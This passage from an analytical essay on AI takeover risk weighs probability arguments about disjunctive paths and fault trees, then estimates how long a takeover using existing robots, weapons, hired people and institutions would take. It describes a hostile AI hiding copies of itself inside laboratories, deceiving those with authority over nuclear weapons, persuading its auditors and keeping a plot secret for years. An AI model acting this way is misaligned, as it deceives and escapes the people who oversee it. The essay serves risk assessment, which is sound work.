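| | Even list | Lopsided list |
|---|---|---|
| New technology works | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Each of the three other paths works | 0.2 | 0.05 |
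| At least one path works (the bracket) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| At least one works, without new technology | 0.49 | 0.14 |

For the even list, the bracket is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8³, or 0.64. Without new technology it is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, so about three quarters of the risk remains. For the lopsided list, almost four fifths of the risk disappears. Both defenders start with four paths and nearly the same total, but only the one with the even list can truthfully say that losing new technology changes little. The disjunctive form of the argument therefore can't show that most of the risk remains after one path is refuted.

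The estimate should fall by the chance that new technology would have worked and every other path would have failed. That chance is 0.15 for the even list and 0.51 for the lopsided one. To show that nanotechnology was only an example, a defender has to argue that an AI able to win with it would usually have won without it.

People who take the risk seriously disagree about how far refuting one path should lower the estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) and replied to Nate Soares's criticisms of it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021). He says there that nanotechnology and biotechnology often seem uniquely frightening as ways for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it can also hack almost anything. Without them, he finds it harder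 to tell stories in which the AI wins by persuasion, economic productivity or seizing conventional weapons. That suggests a few of the paths people can name carry much more of the risk than the others. But he also thinks that methods nobody has thought of could be the biggest danger by far, and refuting the nanotechnology path doesn't directly rule those out.

Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct hacking of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were easily enough to support the argument. Most of these are inventions, so his answer doesn't show how likely an AI would be to win with existing means.

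### Changing what every path needs

A change in c affects all the paths at once. If c is 0.5, the even list gives a takeover chance of 0.32, which falls to 0.24 if critics refute the new-technology path. If they instead show that c is only 0.25, the chance falls to 0.16, although all four paths are still on the list. Adding paths can't bring the chance back to 0.32. Ten paths with a chance of 0.2 each would raise the bracket to 0.89, but the total would be 0.22.

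This favours Ricón's approach of protecting what an AI needs on any path. It can also work against the critics. Suppose c starts at 0.25 and new technology is still on the even list, so the total is 0.16. Critics then refute new technology, but companies start selling capable robots by the million and c rises to 0.5. The total is now 0.24, so the risk has risen by half even though the critics were right about new technology.

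### A failed path as evidence about the others

So far, refuting one path has not changed the probability assigned to the others. This is reasonable if the paths have nothing in common, but a refutation can also be evidence that the other paths are less likely than they seemed.

Suppose that each of four paths works with the same unknown probability r, and that every value of r between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given r, all four paths fail with probability (1 − r)⁴. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the overall chance that they all fail:

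∫₀¹ (1 − r)⁴ dr = 1/5

The chance that at least one works is therefore 0.8. Now critics refute one path. That failure was more likely if r is low, so low values of r become more probable, and the uniform prior turns into the density 2(1 − r). The chance that the other three paths all fail is now:

∫₀¹ 2(1 − r) × (1 − r)³ dr = 2/5

So the chance that at least one of the three remaining paths works is 0.6. If we had learned nothing about r from the failure, it would have been 0.75. Losing a path therefore accounts for only a quarter of the drop from 0.8, and the rest comes from what we learned about the other paths.

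If critics have refuted k of n paths, the chance that at least one of the others works is (n − k)/(n + 1). With four paths, the chance starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.2 with each refutation. With a hundred paths, it starts at 0.99 and is still 0.89 after ten refutations. With an endless list, it stays at 1 after any finite number of refutations.

That last result comes from the uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to r being exactly zero. A fairer prior would give the sceptic's view some probability. Suppose there is an even chance that no path works, perhaps because one obstacle blocks them all, and that otherwise r is uniform and the list is endless. The chance that some path works then starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one refutation, 1/4 after two and 1/10 after eight. It never reaches zero, as Popper's argument implies, but it keeps falling. A defender whose confidence doesn't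 fall must have given the sceptic's view no chance at the start, or must think the refuted paths were unrepresentative.

The refuted paths may well be unrepresentative. Critics tend to attack the path they know how to refute, and Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology partly because its physics had been worked out. Its failure should lower the estimate for the other paths more if it was also the best path anyone could think of than if it was merely the easiest to describe.

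How far one failure should lower the estimate for other paths also depends on its cause. We learn nothing about whether an AI could bribe officials from the fact that a germanium-tipped tool pulls its carbon atoms away again. But titotal's broader complaint, that laboratory work takes time however clever the planner is, also applies to a designed virus and to new kinds of robot. The objection about succeeding on the first attempt applies to any plan that an AI can't rehearse. A shared success rate is therefore too pessimistic about the other paths when one fails because of chemistry, and closer to the truth when it fails because of secrecy, time or missing data.

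Refutations can also be partly wrong, as the 2026 experiments on carbon placement showed for one of titotal's objections. If the critics' arguments lower the chance of new technology from 0.3 to 0.1 rather than to zero, the bracket for the even list falls only to 0.54.

### Estimates that come out too low

This arithmetic depends on the numbers people put in, and how they break up a question can change the answer. Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to estimate the whole risk in stages. He gave six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

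| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AIs that have powerful skills, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
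| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treats the figures as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

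The means of takeover matter mainly to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which doesn't depend on any one technology. His AIs might pay, persuade or blackmail people, manipulate politics, develop technology or threaten destruction, and he thinks they could gain power largely by peaceful means such as selling valuable goods and services. The fifth premise can therefore hold in any of several ways, although the overall argument needs every premise to hold. If ruling out new technology lowered the premise's probability by the same proportion as in the even list, it would fall from 40% to about 30%, and the overall estimate from 5% to about 4%. With the lopsided list's proportions, the premise would fall to about 9% and the overall estimate to about 1%.

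Yudkowsky thinks estimates built this way tend to be too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. His main complaint, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people judge the later stages without properly assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who estimated in stages how likely Donald Trump was to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the late stages using his original view of Trump, instead of imagining what he would believe if Trump had won the early ones.

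The takeover by an adviser that gradually equips the world with robots shows how much this can matter. If each of its seven steps has a 50% chance, the whole story is less than 1% likely. But an AI that has already put copies of itself inside every leading laboratory without anyone finding out must be very good at hiding, and people must be bad at catching it, so the later steps become more likely. If the first three steps have a 50% chance each and the last four have 90% each, the story is about 8% likely. These numbers are illustrative too. They leave the third step as doubtful as before and raise only the chances of the steps that follow if it succeeds.

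Soares adds that people who want to look reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they put about 50% on each of n steps, the answer will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the question is. Six steps give about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%. Soares noticed that 5% lies between 1.5% and 12.5%, and suspected that the method had produced it. The effect was smaller in his own estimates, which were 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He thought both were too low.

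Carlsmith had warned of these problems himself. He also called his figure a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of his premises were false. But he thinks some claims do need many things to go a certain way, such as the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. Judging that as a single event would miss how much it requires. The right number of stages depends on the claim, and if one underlying cause drives several stages, he would make that cause a separate premise. For AI, he suggested that this cause might be very fast progress or general incompetence in our institutions.

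### Estimates that come out too high

The many-paths reply has the opposite weakness, since it can make the total too high. Soares points out that if someone gives each of n paths a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works tends towards (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which is 94% for four paths and 98% for six. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this danger. Even small errors in the estimates can cause it. If ten independent paths each have a 1% chance, the total is about 10%, but someone who gives each path 5% will get 40%. Few people could say whether a secret robot factory has a 1% or a 5% chance of success.

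*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People usually judge an event more likely when its description "unpacks" it into particular cases.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave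 an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the short list's "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

The 100% total limited how far the numbers could rise in that test, but another test had no such limit. The team asked 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each doctor estimated the probability of just one possible outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital alive but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Only one of these could happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature.

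Readers of takeover scenarios are in much the same position as the doctors in Tel Aviv. They consider the virus, then the robots, then the adviser, and each time the alternatives remain vague. Since several paths could work, the chances don't have to add up to 100%, so a reader who has rated each path too high won't notice the mistake by adding them up.

But unpacking can also correct a mistake. The Stanford doctors with the short list may simply have forgotten some diseases, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories to reduce overconfidence. A sceptic who has never thought about existing means may rate "takeover by some other path" too low, and Sotala's table could correct that. The team advises comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For takeover, that would mean also listing how attempts could fail. An informer might expose the plan, a rival laboratory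 might notice the sabotage, workers might cut the power, or the AI might judge the odds too poor and keep doing its job. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternatives lowers the judged probability of the event itself, so a list of failures should lower the estimate.

Soares, arguing from the other side, similarly recommends comparing the conditions for catastrophe with the conditions for survival. In his example, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles it competently. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. Others raise the same objection to long conjunctive arguments for catastrophe.

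### Combining AND and OR in a fault tree

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive, but adds that both are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are true, or if C is. Engineers represent such mixtures with fault trees, which have long been used to study nuclear power station accidents. The disaster goes at the top, with the conditions that could cause it below. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives. To calculate the probability of the disaster, an analyst works up from the bottom, multiplying the chances at each AND gate and, at each OR gate, finding the chance that at least one of the alternatives holds. The formula for c and q is a small fault tree.

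Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a much larger one for an AI that repeatedly improves itself. At the top is an AND gate over six conditions:

- such an AI is possible;
- somebody builds one;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

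Below these, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, somebody might build the AI by copying a whole human brain in software or by inventing a new design. Barrett and Baum include boxes marked "other" for possibilities they haven't thought of. They give no probabilities because they think setting them properly would take much more research.

Confusing AND with OR in a fault tree can change the estimate more than getting a probability wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* the measures to hold the finished superintelligence fail. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* not being contained. If each failure has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the OR version gives 75% and the AND version 25%. The AND version fits their definition of containment better, since either safeguard would be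 enough to stop the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

Elsewhere they mark some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether safe goals would require several safety measures together or just one, and they suggest giving each version a probability.

Their tree has no branch for the means of takeover, because they assume that a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage as soon as containment fails. Someone who wants to add the branch has to choose between two trees. Write S for the shared requirements, N for new technology, and A, B and C for the other paths:

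1. S and (N or A or B or C)
2. N or (S and (A or B or C))

In the first tree, new technology has the same requirements as the other paths, while in the second it meets those requirements itself. Yudkowsky's molecular machines are closer to the second. With the chances from the even list and c at 0.2, the first tree gives a 13% chance of takeover and the second gives 37%, because new technology keeps its full 30% chance whether or not the shared requirements hold. Once critics refute the new-technology path, both trees give 10%.

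The many-paths reply is right that 10% remains in both cases. But a reader who believed the story about molecular machines should cut the estimate by almost three quarters, while one who always thought new technology faced the same obstacles as everything else should cut it by about a quarter. A reader who can't choose between the trees can weight them, as Barrett and Baum suggest. Equal weights lower the estimate from 25% to 10%.

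## How much time a takeover with existing means would take

Someone who rules out molecular machines still has to assess the other paths to an AI takeover, which would take time. Those paths use robots, weapons, people and institutions that exist in 2026 but are under others' control. How long an AI would need depends on how much of each it could use immediately and how much it would have to build, buy or wait for.

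### Robots

Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 354,000 of them (59%) in China. The total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is steady rather than explosive growth.

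Most of these machines are arms fixed in place. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that they have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but that engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could neither see nor think (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). They also belong to many separate companies. An AI that got into their controllers could spoil a lot of production, but it couldn't send a welding arm to repair a power line. To do without human workers, it would need machines that move around and handle unfamiliar jobs, and the closest thing on sale is the humanoid robot.

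Counts of humanoids for 2025 differ by a factor of three. The federation first counted about 7,000 sold, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, put production at over 20,000, ten times the 2024 figure, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). The federation leaves out consumer and military models, which may explain part of the gap. Both agree that few of the robots do useful work. Interact Analysis found only about 10% in real-world use, mostly in small trials, which would mean some 2,000 worldwide. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant, and that many of the others had gone to research institutions or to companies wanting data to train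 AI models.

Sales have since risen fast. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier (The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026)), and over 16,000 in the third quarter (IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026)). Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots greet and guide visitors. Counterpoint still saw only trials in factories and warehouses, and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

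Five companies, led by the Chinese makers Agibot and Unitree, shipped 85% of the humanoid robots sold in the third quarter. RAND worries that a software update could make robots serve a hostile AI, and with so few makers, the AI would need to control only a handful of update systems. But an AI that seized every humanoid at the end of 2026 would probably command fewer than 100,000 machines, many of them in laboratories and theme parks, which would not amount to a workforce. Bank of America's analysts expect makers to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 figure looks too high, because makers would have to ship more than three times as many robots in the last quarter as they did in the third.

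### The growth calculation

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the time it takes to grow by any factor is

time = doubling time × log₂(required increase)

A hundredfold increase takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 doublings. That is 6.6 years at one doubling a year and 3.3 years at two.

A hundredfold increase in industrial robots is a reasonable yardstick for independence from human workers. It would raise their number from 5 million to 500 million, or one for every ten of the five billion people Karnofsky counts as working age. A robot that works around the clock puts in 8,760 hours a year, against about 2,000 for a person, so 500 million robots would work as many hours as some 2.2 billion people. They would have to be far more versatile than today's robots. At the 2025 growth rate of 9%, the number of industrial robots doubles every eight years and takes 53 years to grow a hundredfold.

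By the same formula, secrecy would slow the buildup. Ricón's hidden factory might start with 100 robots, while a government or a large industry might start with 100,000. Reaching 5 million takes 15.6 doublings from the small start and 5.6 from the large one, so at one doubling a year the hidden factory would take ten years longer. It could grow faster by buying motors and chips from the rest of the economy, as humanoid makers did when their output rose tenfold in 2025, but suppliers and customs officers would then see the orders.

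### How fast robots could build robots

The 53-year figure assumes that AI changes little about how quickly companies automate. Binder has made the most detailed estimate of the opposite case, in which AI can do any work that people do. He assumes no new technology beyond that and no superintelligence, so his calculation fits the many-paths reply well. But it isn't independent of the reply's defenders, because the technical post behind his essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), credits Karnofsky with starting the project.

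He starts from the premise that the number of machines limits production today only because there are too few workers to run more of them. Nobody builds a factory without people to staff it, so rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, they could put nearly all their output into more factories and more workers.

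To find the resulting speed, he uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. In simplified form:

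x = Ax + δBx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the material and energy that industries use up, δBx is the output that replaces worn-out buildings and machines, and gBx is the output that adds new ones. The growth rate g is highest when nothing is left for people to consume.

In Binder's model, a robot body costs $30,000 and replacing a human brain takes a million billion operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate. If factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, the maximum growth rate is about 0.79 a year, which means the economy doubles in about ten and a half months (ln 2 ÷ 0.79). If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run as they do now, the economy still doubles in just over two years, because robots and chips make up a small part of what it has to produce.

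Construction delays slow the machine economy more than an ordinary one, because a factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have more than doubled in that time. Binder raises the cost of capital to reflect the wait, recalculates the growth rate, and repeats until the two are consistent. He assumes that robot crews working day and night could finish a plant in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take a year or two. With the delays included, the economy in his model doubles in well under two years.

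| Assumption | Doubling time | Hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| Full automation, all output reinvested | about 1 year | about 6.6 years |
| Full automation, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 11 years |
| Full automation without fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 | up to 13 years |
| Industrial robots at their 2025 growth rate | 8 years | 53 years |

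These speeds are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy doesn't make enough of what *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calls "the stuff that makes stuff". In Binder's model of the changeover, investors outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, so prices rise at first and factories may hire more people. Overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If each later doubling took one year, a hundredfold increase in electricity would take nearly eleven years in total. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

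*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that other estimates assuming full automation are similar, including one that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in 2025. Most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder replies that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. The gap between their numbers comes mostly from whether they assume AI will learn to do nearly all work.

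Binder writes that current systems are not close to that point and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. Nobody knows, then, when his timeline would start. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

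The sharpest technical objection came from a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, who thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required, so a growing economy could order more capacity earlier. He admitted that he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up. Chips matter more for a takeover than their share of output suggests, since the AI runs on them. The computing estimate is also uncertain, with Carlsmith's plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. Binder grants that if replacing a worker took a thousand times more computing than he assumes, growth could slow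 badly until costs fell.

Another commenter asked who would buy all the goods, since people have no use for a new car every other day. Someone replied by imagining a visitor to an alien planet who builds automated factories, which can keep doubling whether or not the native creatures want the products. The questioner had assumed that humans stay in control. If they do, the objection has some force, although rival states might keep building for military reasons. An AI that already ran the economy would not need customers. Lack of demand is therefore a better reason to doubt that people would choose such growth than that an AI could carry it out.

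Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense when forecasting the date of an industrial boom. But the length of a takeover is measured from when a capable and hostile AI exists, and a few extra years could double the time in which somebody might notice it. The delay could also be longer than he allows, since factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. He answers that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine. That argument is more convincing for office work than for mines and power lines.

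He also expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. The same rivalry drives the adviser scenario, in which each group keeps its AI for fear of falling behind.

Fast growth doesn't by itself make an AI independent of human workers. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one. Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 years at one doubling a year. The last 5% of tasks hardly matters for output, but an AI that wants to get rid of its workers would still need the people who do those tasks, and they could stop everything else.

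### Weapons

The most destructive weapons already exist in sufficient numbers, so an AI would not need to build any. People decide whether to fire nuclear warheads, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control that decision. An AI would still need the authority to give the order, or a way to deceive those who have it. A successful deception might take only weeks to arrange, but a nuclear war would wreck the industry the AI depends on.

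Conventional forces are more useful for holding territory, but people still do most of their work. Tanks, warships and artillery need crews and supplies of fuel, food and spare parts. Some defensive guns on ships can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, a looser standard than human approval of every target. Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small armed drones. Armies do not report how many of their weapons can choose targets unaided, and the International Federation of Robotics excludes military machines from its humanoid count, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how fast the human share of firing decisions is shrinking.

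An AI that wanted an army would have to build one or wait for governments to automate theirs. Either way, the time needed depends on industry. Binder argues that an automated economy would need no workers to produce an arsenal and fewer and fewer soldiers to use it, so a country with few people could outgun a populous one. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output. This is a strong argument about an AI that controls such an economy, but the build-up to that point takes years, during which military power still depends on people who can refuse orders.

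An AI might save time by hacking weapons, since breaking into one can take far less time than building one. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the hacking abilities of such models. But an intruder gets to use a hacked weapon only once, or perhaps a few times, before its owners disconnect it, and a captured drone still needs people to recharge and rearm it.

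### Hired and persuaded people

An AI could use human labour sooner than any other means. Online marketplaces already let clients hire strangers without meeting them, and several of the scenarios begin with an AI that earns money and spends it on helpers. Pay secures only limited cooperation, since people ask questions, talk to friends and stop working when the money stops. Persuasion could in principle overcome some of these limits, and there is now good evidence on how well AI persuades.

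*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. The team then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a person or an AI, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the position again afterward. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

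The human opponents were strong. The team ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best persuaders. It also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Many of them returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm also took part.

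| Persuader | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored above the AI's average.

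The AI's advantage appears to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the team made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. Ricón doubted that advertisers had left any surprising manipulation technique for an AI to find. The experiments fit his view, since the AI won by supplying more of what human persuaders already use, but they also show that it doesn't need a new technique to beat the experts.

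The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Giving away pence is a much smaller step than helping to hide a crime. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and the team warns that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. After four and a half months, the team could detect no effect on donations. An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore need to keep talking to its recruits, and each further conversation would add to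 a record that somebody might read during the years the plot had to stay secret.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a badly aligned AI could persuade the people who audit it. They didn't test this, but it may be the most relevant use of AI persuasion, because auditors read what the AI writes as part of their job and a few mistaken approvals could be enough. They also point out that companies that build the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. So developers currently control this influence, and an AI would have to use it without their noticing.

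Recruiting people might therefore take days or weeks, and keeping them would take continuous effort. Hired labour shortens the start of a takeover but can't make an AI independent of people. In the Observatory's route, the AI rules through existing workers, so it depends on their obedience until robots can replace them.

### Decisions that people hand over

Institutions have delegated the most work to AI in software. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The adviser scenario requires this kind of delegation first, because the AI then writes part of the systems that train and supervise its successors. People still decide what to build and can inspect the code, though inspection gets harder as the amount of code grows.

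Companies have barely begun to delegate whole businesses to AI. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop with watching a child run a lemonade stand. In China, Galbot has developed unstaffed shops, and its automated pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan have moved from trial into daily operation, according to IT之家. The software there handles stock and orders under the company's rules but doesn't choose the company's strategy, whereas Google lets its adviser do so in Sotala's scenario.

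In politics, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. AI therefore helps form opinions without holding any office. A minister who reads an AI's summary every morning may depend on it heavily, but the minister still has the legal power to sign.

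An AI that wanted to rule through institutions would thus lack legal authority, and it would need people to keep delegating to it even when its advice began to look odd. Companies could become that dependent within several years if AI advice were better. Binder notes that firms and individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Governments have more reason to hesitate, but Binder describes a change that might eventually weaken their resistance. States have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over their rulers, and automation would remove that need much as oil wealth does in some countries today. Binder is writing about human rulers who ignore their people, but those rulers would in turn depend on whatever ran their factories and army.

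### From weeks to decades

These delays can overlap. An AI could hire people in its first month while companies keep building robots and governments keep connecting weapons, so the total time depends on the slowest step the AI can't do without. It could gain control through institutions before the robots were ready, but it couldn't kill the workers before then unless it accepted the long and uncertain recovery that Byrnes and his critic argued about.

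The time a takeover would take also depends on who builds the robots. If companies fill the world with capable robots for ordinary commercial reasons, an AI that turns hostile afterwards would not have to wait for them to be built. The preparation would have taken decades, but the seizure itself might take days. A takeover with existing means can therefore be as sudden as one with new technology, but only once capable robots are already widespread. Estimates of how long a takeover takes often differ because some people count from the first robot factory and others from the first hostile act.

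| Course of events | Timescale | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's molecular machines | Everyone dies at a preset moment, after a hidden spread around the world | The technology is possible and works on the first attempt |
| Seizure of robots and weapons already in use | Perhaps days or weeks, after years or decades of ordinary automation | Capable robots are common, and an AI can take over many at once |
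| Byrnes's rebuilding from salvaged chips and robots | Money and access within days or weeks, then a long recovery, which his critic first put at 300 to 3,000 years | Some existing means kills everyone at once |
| Sable's virus | Months of preparation, a tenth of humanity dead within six months, superintelligence three years after the escape | A virus designed on a computer works as planned, and robots replace the dead |
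| Binder's automated economy | Several years for the first doubling, then about one a year; a hundredfold increase in roughly 9 to 11 years | AI can do human work, owners reinvest most output, and governments allow it |
| The adviser that equips the world with robots | A few years to about twenty | Rival laboratories keep their advisers, and nobody proves that the AIs are compromised |
| Gradual displacement at the present pace of automation | About fifty years for a hundredfold increase in industrial robots | AI doesn't speed up the building of robots, and people keep handing over work and decisions |

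## How decisive a takeover with existing means could be

An AI takeover that lasts ten years could still end in control that nobody can reverse, but much more can go wrong for the AI. Yudkowsky's molecular machines leave almost no time for the plan to fail, because the attack that reveals the AI's intentions also kills everyone who could respond. An AI that works through robots, hired people and institutions has to survive a long period in which it holds some power but people can still take it back.

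### What a single strike avoids

When an attack fails, people learn the AI's goal and how it pursued it. They can delete it, search its records and change how they train its successor. Even if the first move succeeds, governments still have armies that might bomb data centres or cut off the electricity. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a related danger in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. Nuclear powers that expect AI to give their rivals good defences have a reason to use their weapons before those defences arrive. A slow shift of power could therefore set off a war that the AI did not intend and that would wreck the industry it runs on.

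A slow takeover also needs helpers, who can change sides. Someone who rents a warehouse to a mysterious company may call the police after learning what is inside. Other companies' AIs may defend their owners or seek control for themselves. Workers can also strike if robots haven't yet replaced them.

Killing everyone at once would remove all these difficulties, provided the weapon worked on its first use. If it failed, people would learn that the AI planned to exterminate them and could still react.

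### Whether an AI would wait until it could win

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get no useful failures to learn from. Their book divides the future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and an "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only in the "before" period, and those methods have to work on the first try in the "after" period.

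Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They think AIs will spend a long time in a middle range, which they illustrate with Microsoft. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down or use it like a simple tool, yet Microsoft couldn't conquer the world. AIs at that level would sometimes resist control and sometimes fail, and people would notice the problems and correct them, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. Barnett and colleagues also imagine parents genetically engineering smarter children for many generations. The descendants would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but ordinary people would have had generations to observe them and adjust.

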